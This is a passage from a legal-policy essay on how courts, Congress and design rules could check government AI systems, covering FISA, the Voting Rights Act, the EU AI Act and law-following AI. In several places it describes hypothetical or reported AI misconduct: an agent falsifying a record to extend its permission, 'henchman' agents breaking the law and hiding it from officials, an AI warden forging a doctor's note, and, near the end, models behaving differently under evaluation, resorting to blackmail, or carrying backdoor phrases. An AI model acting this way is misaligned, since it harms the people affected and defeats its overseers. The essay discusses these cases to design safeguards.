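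An order to stop using an AI system can also affect far more people than anyone intended. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including the cyber-defenders who had special access to one of them. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. That order came from an agency, but a judge who misunderstood how a system worked could cause the same kind of disruption.

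Perez also studied 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of them. This suggests failures to stop are common, but it cannot show whether they outnumber mistaken stops, because a collection of AI harms would mostly miss the harm from switching off useful systems.

Judges can reduce the risk by writing precise orders. An order could let a cyber-defence system block intrusions but require a person to approve any counterattack. Even that could delay the military by a few decisive seconds, so the case for judicial restraint is strongest here. It is much weaker for ordinary casework. If a court wrongly pauses an AI system that cancels benefits, the government pays some ineligible people for a few more weeks.

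The Supreme Court has been moving away from such distinctions. *The Regrettable Rebirth of Irreparable Harm to the Government* (Yaradi, 2026) counted 32 emergency applications to the Court from the second Trump administration, and the Court has granted most of what the administration asked for. Yaradi attributes this largely to the idea that the government suffers irreparable harm whenever a judge blocks one of its actions. On that view, pausing benefit cancellations is irreparable harm just as pausing cyber-defence is, and the government need not show what harm either pause would do.

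### Is speed a virtue?

The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes White House spokesperson Davis Ingle as saying that President Trump was moving at "lightning speed" because "we don't have time to waste". The argument for speed is serious. Voters often complain that government is slow, and an agency that uses AI to approve a disability claim in a day helps the applicant.

The law professor Aziz Huq replies that the administration also uses speed against people with good legal claims. In some cases, he says, it illegally cut off funding that the recipients depended on, and even a temporary loss discouraged them from suing. Huq calls this "a striking use of practical power to outrun law". Pamela Karlan, of Stanford, thinks Trump differs in kind from earlier presidents because he is "daring courts to stop him" on so many subjects.

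Leah Litman, of the University of Michigan, mainly blames the Supreme Court. She says its focus on technical obstacles gives the executive enough time to finish what it is doing. The Court had just let work on the White House ballroom continue, on the ground that the challengers probably lacked standing. Vladeck, in *Four Lessons From the Ballroom*, thinks that decision cannot be reconciled with the Court's 1992 precedent. If he is right, the decision also weakens Bray's argument about legitimacy, because limits on courts earn public trust only if judges apply them consistently.

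The government's lawyers have not always favoured speed. D. John Sauer, now the solicitor general, defended the ballroom by telling the Supreme Court that crews were working 20 hours a day and had passed the point of no return. As Trump's personal lawyer, he had earlier urged the same court not to decide his client's immunity from prosecution "at breakneck speed".

### Can voters and Congress keep up?

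Bray's argument about the role of judges applies however fast officials work, because a court that decides only the cases before it is doing its job whether an agency takes a year or a minute. His argument about democracy is weaker when officials work quickly, because voters and Congress may act too late to correct a policy. House elections come every two years, and an AI system could cancel a hundred thousand people's benefits in an afternoon. Voters could later punish the officials and Congress could compensate the victims, but neither could prevent the evictions that happened in the meantime.

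Rozenshtein suggests that the bureaucracy's slowness may be "a feature, not a bug", because it leaves room for professional independence and dissent. O'Keefe and colleagues make the related point that checks and balances may rest on assumptions about technology that AI will overturn.

Bray accepts part of this. On the Battle of the Branches podcast, he agreed that presidents were doing more and that Congress had become "somnolent", especially when the president's party controlled it, leaving "very little check right now". He guessed that the Supreme Court had tolerated universal injunctions for ten years partly because somebody had to restrain presidents if Congress would not.

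He would still rather Congress acted than judges enlarged their own powers. *CASA* rested on a statute, and he agreed on the podcast that the decision left room for Congress to authorise broader relief. He doubts how far Congress could go, however, because he believes the Constitution itself prevents courts from giving remedies to people outside a case. Congress could also limit the AI systems directly, but Rozenshtein points out that a president can veto any bill that does so.

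## The view that a court should approve the action first

Supporters of pre-clearance want to change who benefits from delay. In an ordinary lawsuit, the government can keep acting while the judge considers the case. If it needs the court's approval first, it has to wait, and the action can't harm people in the meantime.

Congress chose this approach in the Voting Rights Act of 1965 because lawsuits had failed to keep up with officials. When a federal court struck down a rule that kept Black citizens from voting, some Southern states wrote another, and the Justice Department had to sue again. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), holding that Congress could "shift the advantage of time and inertia" from the wrongdoers to their victims. The same problem would arise if an agency's AI agents could redesign a blocked programme overnight.

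O'Keefe and colleagues raise a version of this idea for State AI when they ask whether Congress should have to approve each ExecAI system for particular functions. They don't specify how approval would work, but lawmakers have tried several forms of prior approval in other fields.

### Voting rules

Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act applied to states and counties that Congress selected with a formula based on past use of literacy tests and similar devices and on low voter registration or turnout. Officials there needed federal approval before making any change to voting, even moving a polling station. They could ask the US attorney general or sue for approval before three federal judges in Washington. Either way, they had to prove that the change had no discriminatory purpose and would not leave minority voters worse off.

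If the attorney general did not object to a new rule within 60 days, officials could use it. They could ask for a faster answer, but the Act had no emergency exception that let them use the rule while they waited. After an objection the old rule stayed in force, although officials could still ask the Washington court to decide the matter afresh.

If officials skipped the process, voters could sue. The voters had to show only that the Act covered the change and that nobody had cleared it, so the judge did not need to decide whether the change was discriminatory. This may be the feature most worth copying for State AI. Under a similar rule, a woman whose benefits stopped could win by proving that the agency had no approval.

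In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula because it relied on decades-old data. Section 5 remains law but now applies only where a judge has ordered it. The Court objected to Congress treating some states differently from others, and that objection would not prevent Congress from imposing pre-clearance on federal agencies.

### Surveillance of one target at a time

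The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created a court that meets in secret to approve wiretaps of foreign spies and the people who work for them. Under the U.S. Code, the Chief Justice chooses its 11 judges from the ordinary federal trial courts, for terms of up to seven years.

A federal officer applies for an order with the attorney general's approval. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, the officer must identify or describe the target and swear to the facts. Those facts must give probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that a foreign power or agent is using the phone or account in question. The government also needs acceptable rules on what it will keep about Americans. Only the government attends the hearing. An order lasts up to 90 days against a US citizen or permanent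 resident, and up to a year against a foreign power or a foreign agent.

The judge must act as quickly as possible but has no fixed deadline. In an emergency, the attorney general can start the surveillance at once but must tell a judge at the time and apply within seven days. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* requires the surveillance to end after seven days without approval, or earlier if a judge refuses. Without a judge's approval, the government cannot use the results as evidence, and it can use information about Americans only with their consent or, if somebody's life or safety is at risk, with the attorney general's approval.

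A judge who refuses an application must give written reasons. The government cannot take the same application to another of the 11 judges, but it can appeal to a three-judge Court of Review and then to the Supreme Court. A target who never learns of the surveillance cannot appeal an approval. To compensate, Congress requires the court to appoint outside advisers in cases that raise new or significant legal questions, unless the court finds this inappropriate. Lawyers designated by the court must also review applications against Americans and tell the judge about any weaknesses.

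The emergency rule suits surveillance because much of the harm comes from what the government later does with the information, and a judge can forbid that. It would work badly for an AI system that cuts off benefits, because someone could lose her home on the fifth day and would not be helped if a judge refused approval on the seventh.

### Approving a whole programme

The FISA court could not approve every foreign target separately. US intelligence agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 of FISA in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If every target had needed its own order, each of the court's 11 judges would have had to decide about 87 applications a day, every day of the year, in addition to the cases in their own courts.

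Section 702, which Congress passed in 2008, allowed the government to conduct surveillance "programmatically rather than individually", in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certified a category of surveillance aimed at foreigners abroad. They also gave the court their rules for choosing targets, handling information about Americans and searching the collected data. The judges checked that the certification was complete and that the rules complied with the statute and with the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. The government did not have to show probable cause against anyone or list the accounts it would monitor.

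The court had 30 days to decide, or up to 60 if it appointed an outside adviser, and it could extend the time for good cause. In an emergency, officials could begin surveillance first and file within seven days. If the judges found a defect, the U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States* let the government either correct it within 30 days or stop. During an appeal, surveillance could continue until the Court of Review decided whether the correction had to take effect immediately. That decision was due within 60 days. The FISA court could also approve a programme with conditions, and Blakeway-Phillips (2025) describes one certification the court approved subject to reporting requirements.

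Officials could also amend their rules and use the new version before a judge had seen it, as long as they submitted it within seven days. With State AI, that would be a serious loophole, because an agency can change an AI agent's instructions several times a day and so could always be running a version that no judge had reviewed.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance continues under an approval from March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that this approval runs until 17 March 2027. After that, the government will generally need individual FISA orders unless Congress restores the law.

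### Live facial recognition in Europe

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans police from using live biometric identification in public places, for example with cameras that compare passing faces to a watchlist. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions that member states may allow: searching for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life, and searching for suspects in certain serious crimes.

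Police who want to use an exception must send a reasoned request to a judge or to an independent authority whose decision is binding. According to *Prohibited AI Practices*, an online guide to the Act, they must show that the use is necessary and proportionate for a permitted purpose, and must normally have assessed its effect on fundamental rights beforehand. The request must also limit the time, place and people the search will cover. The Act leaves any deadline for the decision to national law.

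Article 5(3), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets police start without approval in urgent cases if they apply for it within 24 hours. The European Commission's *Recital 35* limits this to situations where it is "effectively and objectively impossible" to get approval beforehand, and police must explain why they did not apply earlier. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. This is much stricter than Section 702, which let the government continue while it corrected a defect or appealed.

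The recital also calls for "express and specific" authorisation of each use. A police force therefore could not easily get one yearly approval for its whole camera network.

The AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. A recital reprinted by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, extends the exclusion to systems originally sold for civilian or police use. An intelligence service could therefore run the same cameras as the police without approval under the Act. Scholars writing on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, argue that EU data-protection law still provides some protection, because its national-security exclusion has limits.

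### Courts for drone strikes

In September 2011 an American drone strike in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen whom officials accused of planning attacks for al-Qaeda. A year earlier, his father had asked a federal court to forbid the killing. The judge dismissed the case, holding that the father lacked standing and that the Constitution left such decisions to the elected branches.

At a Senate hearing in February 2013, Senators Dianne Feinstein and Angus King raised the idea of a court like the FISA court for targeted strikes. King was concerned about strikes on American citizens. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, said that some independent check on strikes against Americans deserved serious consideration. A judge could have reviewed the decision to put someone on a target list, days or weeks before any strike. The judge could have applied the Obama administration's own test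 for killing a citizen abroad, requiring officials to prove that the target was a senior enemy operative who posed an imminent threat and whom US forces could not feasibly capture.

Jeh Johnson, who had recently left as the Pentagon's top lawyer, gave the main practical objection to advance approval in a speech at Fordham University that March. He said a judge's approval might be out of date by the time of the strike, because whether a threat is imminent and whether capture is feasible can change until the last moment. James Robertson, a retired judge who had served on the FISA court, objected in *The Washington Post* that judges decide disputes between parties and should not advise the government on whom it may kill. President Obama said in May 2013 that a special court would bring in a third branch of government but would raise "serious constitutional issues", and Congress never created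 one.

Vladeck preferred to let relatives sue for damages after a strike. Israel's Supreme Court had also relied partly on review after the strike. In 2006 it refused to either approve or ban the army's targeted killings as a whole, but set conditions for each strike and required an independent investigation afterwards.

For an AI weapon that selects targets within seconds, a judge could at most approve a target list or the rules of engagement. Johnson's objection would be even stronger, because the facts would change faster than anyone could report them to a court.

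### Approving the act, the class or the system

A judge who reviews each act separately sees the particular person and the evidence against her. But reviewing 100,000 benefit decisions at ten minutes each would take one judge more than eight years of full-time work. Individual approval is practical only for rare decisions with grave or irreversible effects, such as putting a citizen on a target list. O'Keefe and colleagues ask what AI tools could help the judiciary keep up with the executive. These could sort applications and find inconsistencies, but if judges relied on them for the decision itself, one AI system would in effect be approving another's actions.

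With programme approval, a judge can examine a rule once, before an agency applies it to thousands of people. The judge can ask whether the law permits the rule, how often the data are wrong and what happens to someone who objects. But nobody checks each decision, so the court could approve a sound rule that the agents then apply badly.

The two levels can work together. The current debate over Section 702 is partly about whether the government should need a warrant to search its collection for Americans' communications, even though a court has already approved the programme that gathered them. Congress already requires internal approval for the riskiest searches. FBI staff need the deputy director's approval to search for an elected official or a news organisation, and a lawyer's approval to use "batch job technology", which runs many searches at once. A State AI law could allow agents to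 review files under the programme's approval but require individual approval before they detain anyone.

Some AI, such as cyber-defence, must act in seconds, so a court's only realistic chance to influence it would be to approve the system before deployment. The court could ban automatic counterattacks before the first intrusion. Approving the system would mean much less for a general-purpose agent, because the same model can both send out overdue payments and unlawfully cancel them. Each update to the model would also raise the question of whether the old approval still applied.

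The US executive already controls the release of some private frontier models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls this a de facto licensing system and argues that the president should not control it alone. The think tank wants companies to be able to go to court when the government restricts a model. A rule for State AI would instead have to make the government ask someone else for permission.

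### An agent that must stop and apply

Suppose Congress required court approval before a benefits agency could let AI agents stop anyone's payments, and the agency wanted to stop paying people who had died. It asks the court to approve a class of cases that meet these conditions:

1. A state death record matches the recipient's name, date of birth and Social Security number.
2. The agency has written to the recipient and waited 30 days without a reply.
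3. No surviving dependant is entitled to the payment.
4. Staff can restore the payment within a day if the recipient turns out to be alive.

The agency must prove that the rule is lawful and reasonably accurate, as officials had to justify a voting change under Section 5. Nothing about the programme is secret, so a lawyer for the recipients can argue against it. The judge approves the class for a year and orders the agency to check a random sample of files each month.

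An agent then opens a file in which the name and Social Security number match but the dates of birth differ by one digit. The recipient is probably dead, but the file is outside the class, so the agent has to let the payment continue and add the file to a list. By the end of the week, the list has 4,000 files. The agency files one application to widen the class to cases in which a hospital or relative has confirmed the death. The agent cannot stop those payments unless the judge agrees.

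If each payment were $1,500 a month, a month's delay would cost up to $6 million, and the agency might not recover all of it. But the delay would help avoid cutting off people who are still alive.

FISA has a similar rule for when analysts discover that a foreign target is inside the United States. Surveillance can continue for at most 72 hours, and only if the head of the agency finds that stopping would threaten somebody's life or safety. The agency must promptly seek emergency approval, and without it generally cannot keep what it collected in those hours.

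In the benefits example, someone also has to decide whether a file belongs to the class. If the agent decides, its mistakes can extend the court's permission to files outside the class. It could even "correct" a date of birth in one database and then report a match. A safer design would have a separate, simple program check the conditions against records that the agent cannot edit, and block any stop-payment command that does not meet them. The agent's willingness to refuse would be an additional safeguard.

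An emergency exception would need to limit how many people it affects as well as how long it lasts, because agents could cut off every recipient in the first hour of a seven-day exception. Congress might let the agency freeze up to 500 payments for 72 hours and require it to repay the money with interest if the judge refused approval.

The law would also have to settle what happens if the judge does not answer. Under Section 5, a voting change could take effect if the attorney general did not respond. That rule would be dangerous here, because an agency could use AI to draft thousands of applications, faster than judges could read them, and wait for the deadline to pass. FISA has the opposite rule for emergency surveillance, which must stop after seven days unless a judge approves it. If unanswered applications were likewise denied, the agency would have a reason to send fewer and clearer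 ones.

### Constitutional objections

The Constitution lets federal courts decide "cases" and "controversies", meaning real disputes between opposing parties. In 1793 President Washington's administration asked the Supreme Court justices 29 legal questions about staying neutral in the war between Britain and France. The justices declined to answer, and federal courts have refused to give advisory opinions ever since. An agency that asks a judge whether its planned AI programme is legal may seem to be asking for an advisory opinion.

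Justice Black made this objection to the Voting Rights Act in *Katzenbach*. He did not think a state and the federal government had a real dispute when the state merely wanted to know in advance whether it could use a new law. The majority replied that the Act had already suspended the new law, so a state that wanted to use it had an immediate conflict with the federal government. Congress could create a similar conflict by forbidding an AI programme until a court approved it.

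A federal agency would still need an opponent. In a Section 5 case, the state's opponent was the United States, but a federal agency is part of the United States. The people affected could oppose an application for an open programme, but for a secret one Congress would have to rely on something like the FISA court's outside advisers, who assist the judge but are not parties to the case.

Lower courts upheld FISA in the 1980s partly by comparing its orders to search warrants, which judges have long issued after hearing only from the government. A defendant can often challenge a warrant later at trial. Vladeck argued in a 2015 article that the comparison is weaker when the FISA court approves whole programmes. It would be weaker still for approval of an AI system. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court repeated that Congress generally cannot give federal judges executive or administrative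 duties, and testing software before an agency deploys it looks more like inspection than judging.

Congress could use an independent authority instead of a court, as the EU allows, but an American president might be able to dismiss its members. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether oversight bodies can remain independent while the Supreme Court strengthens the president's control over the executive branch.

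The other main objection is that the Constitution makes the president commander in chief of the armed forces. Supporters of presidential power would say that a judge who could veto a strike had taken over part of the command. In 2002 the FISA Court of Review assumed that the president had inherent power to gather foreign intelligence without a warrant, and said that FISA could not reduce that power.

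But the Constitution also gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. In the steel seizure case, Justice Jackson wrote that the president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. Congress could probably require court approval before an agency used AI to cancel benefits, since that has nothing to do with military command. Its authority would be much weaker if it required a judge's permission for each strike in a war it had authorised. A law requiring the military to get approval to use AI against Americans at home would be somewhere in between.

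### National AGI projects

Some proposals would have the government fund or direct the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Such a project could give the executive branch the most capable State AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It asked Congress to give the executive branch long-term contracting powers and funding, and to give AI supplies top priority under the defence procurement system. Neither measure would give courts a role in deciding how the government could use the finished system.

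People could still bring ordinary lawsuits, with their problems of timing and secrecy. Congress could do more by attaching conditions to the system's funding. For instance, it could bar the government from using the system for domestic surveillance or arrests until a court had approved the programme. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how far Congress can go in limiting ExecAI through conditions on procurement. Congress would have the most bargaining power before the project began, when the president still needed its money to build the system.

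## The view that the AI itself must obey the law and the courts

A court that approves a programme still has to trust the software to stay within the approval. Supporters of law-following AI would design the software itself to obey the law, even if no judge ever hears about the case. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, *Fordham Law Review*, 2025) makes the fullest argument for this. Two of its four authors, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter, later co-wrote the ExecAI article.

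### What the agent would refuse

Developers will want an AI agent to be loyal to its principal, the person or organisation it works for. A law-following agent would be loyal too, but it would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. If an agency official told it to find out who leaked a document, it could search the agency's records but would not hack a journalist's phone.

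O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal and is worth the risk. A henchman might obey the law most of the time, like a drug smuggler who stays under the speed limit to avoid the police.

Many earlier scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. The Fordham article considers this assumption out of date because AI models can already read statutes and court decisions. An agent could also look up changes in the law and consult a lawyer about a hard case. The article gives priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and the basic rules against injuring other people, and does not insist that an agent obey every law.

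One worry is that software might enforce rules more strictly than anyone intended. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of more than forty scholars at Cambridge. It notes that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. This worry is weaker for State AI, because an agency that wants to skip a required hearing does not deserve the leeway that drivers may.

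### Why threats do not work on an AI

An official who breaks the law risks prison, a lawsuit and a ruined reputation. An AI agent cannot go to prison and has no career to lose, so unless its designers build it to follow the law, its main reason to obey is to keep its principal out of trouble. That reason is weak if the principal has legal immunity.

Court orders have the same weakness. A judge can order an official to prevent an agent from breaking the law, and punish the official for contempt if the agent does so anyway. But O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a henchman would still break the order if it could do so without exposing its principal to punishment. It might even hide the act from the official, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it.

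This is a prediction about agents that developers train only for loyalty. AI companies already instruct their models to follow the law, so the first agents that governments buy may not be henchmen. But a government could ask for a version without those instructions. The Cambridge scholars disagreed about whether lawsuits could keep companies' AI agents within the law. O'Keefe and colleagues report that few of them disputed that the threat of liability would deter governments' AI agents less than it deters government employees.

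### The AI warden

In the Fordham article's main example, a state prisoner has to take medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. After the prisoner says something disrespectful to a guard, the warden decides to make an example of them and forges a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacist to withhold the remaining doses. The prisoner tries to reach a lawyer to get a temporary restraining order, but the lawyer cannot return the call until the next day, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged.

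The paper assumes that the state is immune from lawsuits under its own law, as Alabama largely is, but the prisoner can still sue the warden under Section 1983, the federal statute that lets people sue state and local officials for violating the Constitution. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that prison officials violate the Eighth Amendment if they are deliberately indifferent to a prisoner's serious medical needs, so the warden could not plausibly claim the law was unclear. The state would probably pay the damages for the warden, as states usually do.

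Now suppose an AI agent runs the prison by sending orders to the staff, and it forges the same note. The prisoner suffers the same injury but has nobody to sue. Section 1983 allows suits only against a "person", which the AI is not. The medical staff believed the note, and an honest mistake does not ordinarily violate the Eighth Amendment. The state itself is still immune, and there is no judgment against a warden for it to pay.

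A lawyer would probably try suing the official who put the AI in charge, but would have to show that the official was personally at fault. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could instead let people sue the federal government for harm done by its AI henchmen. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points to Spanish investment funds and British unit trusts, which are not legal persons but have their own assets and can face lawsuits and penalties. An AI warden with a similar fund could pay damages.

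Money would not restore the prisoner's sight, though, and the restraining order would have come too late whether the warden was a human or an AI. A warden that refused to forge the note would have prevented the injury. The paper proposes barring AI agents from certain government jobs unless somebody has shown that they reliably follow the law. It compares this to the rules that keep people with felony convictions out of the FBI and usually deny them security clearances.

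The jobs they have in mind include surveillance, prosecution, policing and running prisons. An agent that designs leaflets for national parks might need no such proof. They also consider banning government AI agents altogether but doubt this would be wise, because the public would miss out on better services, foreign governments might gain an advantage, and officials may need AI to supervise the AI that companies use.

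### Proof before deployment

The Fordham article proposes fines and lawsuits against people who develop or use AI henchmen, but would not rely on them for government AI agents, because violations may be hard to detect and immunity blocks many claims. It would instead require the government to test each agent and deploy it in a sensitive role only if it reached a minimum score. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress make these requirements a condition of agencies' funding to buy and run the agents.

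The article adds several ways to enforce the rule:

- Courts could cancel regulatory orders that came from an AI henchman, much as they already set aside unlawful agency decisions.
- Government agents could refuse to deal with any other agent that lacked a digital ID showing its test results.
- Manufacturers could design AI chips that run only certified agents, and Congress could require the government to use those chips.

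Cancellation would probably help plaintiffs most. If the law treated every untested agent as a henchman, plaintiffs would only have to show that the agency had skipped the test, much as voters could block a voting change that had not been approved in advance. The chips would make it harder for officials to swap in an untested agent later. But whoever issued the certificates would have great power, and the issuer might be another part of the executive branch.

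### Obeying court orders automatically

The ExecAI article only asks whether automatic compliance with court orders is possible. In one possible design, the court would send the agency's system a digitally signed order along with the written one. The system would check the signature, block the commands the order covers and report to the court what it had blocked. If an appeals court granted a stay, a second signed message would lift the block. This design would let a judge halt a programme within minutes of ruling, even if officials were slow to comply.

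Turning the judge's words into a block would be the difficult part. An order might forbid an agency to stop payments "without an adequate hearing", and the two sides may disagree about which hearings are adequate. The judge could ask them to agree on sample files that the system must block or allow, but that would take time. The system would also need protection against forged orders. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly ask whether an enemy might exploit legal limits built into military AI.

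Automatic compliance could also give one judge great power. The Fordham article raises the concern that a single district judge could change how every law-following agent interprets a law. It suggests that three judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear disputes about the law that governs these agents. Three judges take longer to assemble than one, so in an emergency a single judge would probably still have to order a short pause. After *Trump v. CASA*, even a panel might have to limit its order to the plaintiffs unless they had brought a class action.

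### Waiting before acts that nobody can undo

A built-in waiting period would give people time to reach a court. Suppose the prison's software could not stop a prescribed medicine until 72 hours after notifying the prisoner and the prisoner's lawyer. The lawyer who called back the next day would have had about two days to find a judge while the prisoner kept taking the medicine. The notice is as important as the delay, because people can't use a waiting period they don't know about.

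Delay is sometimes dangerous. If the medicine were causing a severe allergic reaction, the doctor would have to be able to stop it at once. But the warden in the example exploited that authority by forging the doctor's note, so the software would need to confirm an urgent request with the doctor directly.

For weapons, any delay has to be much shorter. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a delay of at least five seconds between an AI's recommendation to kill and the strike. The proposal draws partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars, which found that drivers need about three seconds to grasp what is happening and gain little from having more than about seven. Commanders could waive the delay, and it would not apply to systems that intercept incoming rockets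 and shells.

A five-second delay might let an officer notice a mistake, but it needs to last days to give a judge time to act. A delay that long is realistic for benefits, deportations and prison discipline, but not for combat. Even a day's notice may be too short, as it was in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*.

### Records, and judges who review the audit

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine AI agents at the tax agency that pick the president's opponents for audits and leave no record of a conscious decision to do so, so the victims would have little evidence to show a judge. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes requiring agencies to keep a "Model and System Dossier" for any AI they rely on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would become part of the administrative record, the documents that courts examine when they review an agency's decision.

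The dossier would describe what the system decides, where its data came from and whether people check its output. It would give error rates for different groups, the results of attempts to make the system fail, and a log of every change. It would name the officials responsible and identify anything a vendor refuses to disclose. A judge could order the vendor to disclose that information in confidence to the court and the plaintiff's experts.

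If an update substantially changed who wins, or which facts matter, the agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effect. This would make it harder to change a policy by quietly adjusting a model. An agency might still avoid this requirement by making many small updates, unless it had to compare each new version with the one it originally documented.

Caputo then proposes a new way for courts to review such systems, called "deference to audit". The judge would ask whether the agency had tested and monitored the model properly and whether an independent auditor had verified the results, rather than whether the model had handled every case correctly. If these conditions were met, she would presume that the technical side of the agency's work was reasonable; otherwise she would be more sceptical. A challenger could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias that the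 audit had missed.

An alternative is to make the AI explain each decision. Caputo would check these explanations against the record and against how the system behaves in similar cases, because a language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with what produced its answer, or cite evidence that does not exist.

Review by audit would suit emergencies, because the agency would have done most of the work before anyone sued. It protects individuals less well. A system that is right 99 percent of the time will still make 10,000 mistakes in a million cases, and a woman cannot learn from a good audit whether her case is one of them. Accuracy also does not make a rule legal, so an AI that skips a required hearing breaks the law even if it identifies ineligible people accurately.

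The auditors also need to be independent. Caputo suggests a mix of agency staff, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office and a central reviewer, perhaps in the White House budget office. Most of these belong to the executive branch. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the president. An auditor the president can dismiss has a reason to be lenient with a system the president favours. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so it is probably the best placed of the four to check the others.

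### Who decides what the law means?

No court can settle a disputed point of law in the seconds before an AI agent acts. The agent could rely on its own reading, but O'Keefe and colleagues fear that it might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. Federal judges similarly predict how a state's highest court would rule when a case depends on unclear state law.

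The prediction would need limits. An agent must not count an act as legal just because it could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or get a presidential pardon. It should also ignore the chance that nobody will have standing to sue, or it would treat many secret programmes as lawful because no court would ever rule on them. The paper acknowledges that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court, so an agent may have few decisions on which to base a prediction.

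Mistakes would also spread further than they do now. If a thousand caseworkers read an unclear statute separately, some will probably get it right, whereas a thousand copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake. When a legal question is disputed and the consequences are serious, the sensible default is for the AI to stop and ask a person. The workshop report accepts that an agent should sometimes consult lawyers, but warns that doing so for every legal question would make it far less efficient.

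If the agent asks the government's lawyers, the president may in effect be supplying the answer. Presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and they usually leave this to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If agents must accept the office's opinions, a president who wants to do something illegal needs only a lawyer willing to approve it, and every agent will then comply. Human officials are bound by the same opinions, but some object, resign or talk to the press.

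The Fordham article leaves open whether Congress could require agents to reject a president's interpretation. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are "good arguments" that a law-following requirement would not intrude on the president's authority, but they do not give those arguments. They want the case to be "airtight" because the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to executive power. Congress could reduce the conflict by telling agents to follow court rulings where they exist and the Office's opinions where they don't, with a short list of acts that no opinion could authorise.

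Even when a law's text is clear, an AI has to choose between its literal meaning and its purpose. Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent that follows only the wording will find ways to defeat the law's purpose while technically complying. Following the purpose instead requires moral and social judgements, which law-following AI was supposed to reduce. Human judges disagree about this too, but they publish their reasons and other judges can overrule them.

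### Acts that are alarming but arguably legal

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted permission to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* (2026), by a former CIA lawyer, argues that this phrase rules out very little in national security, where courts have decided few cases. The lawyer imagines drones waiting in every country with orders to kill that country's leader if the software decides that the killing would serve American interests. The lawyer thinks this should be illegal, but expects that the Pentagon could make an arguable case that it is legal. Before any attack, a challenger might be unable to show standing, and a judge might decide that war powers belong to the elected branches.

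O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, concedes that law-following AI cannot solve this problem by itself, because using a loophole is legal by definition. He describes a system that combines data the government has collected lawfully, finds thousands of undetected crimes and recommends prosecutions. Officials could use it against their opponents and ignore their allies. Each prosecution might have a sound legal basis, and defendants can rarely prove that prosecutors singled them out.

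He proposes adding approval by Congress. A statute would forbid advanced AI in "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military operations at home. Congress could then pass a law allowing a particular system, with rules on who may use it, for what purposes and with which updates. Simple, narrow systems and testing would be exempt. Members of Congress could reject a system because they distrusted its general character, much as senators can reject a nominee, even if nobody could write that objection into a general rule.

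O'Keefe accepts that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked. Under a default ban, gridlock would keep an unapproved system out of use, although it would also delay good ones. But a Congress loyal to the president might approve a dangerous system. The former CIA lawyer suggests limits that do not depend on Congress or on what the law allows. AI companies could review new military uses and withdraw their products, and people would have to take a meaningful part in decisions about autonomous weapons.

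### Can a judge check the design?

Judges cannot tell whether an agent is law-following by looking at the billions of numbers inside its model, so they would have to rely on tests. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully during tests and differently once supervision weakens. She cites a 2024 study of models that adjusted their behaviour when they recognised an evaluation, and 2025 experiments by Anthropic in which agents resorted to deception and blackmail, often despite explicit prohibitions. These experiments do not show how often a deployed government agent would do the same, but they are a good reason not to treat a high test score as proof that an agent follows the law.

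Somebody could also build in a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that turns off the legal limits, and the agent would pass every test that did not include the phrase. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan raise both problems and say that anyone who wants law-following AI must address them. According to the workshop report, legal test questions can also leak into a model's training data, and a model that does well on one jurisdiction's law may do badly on another's.

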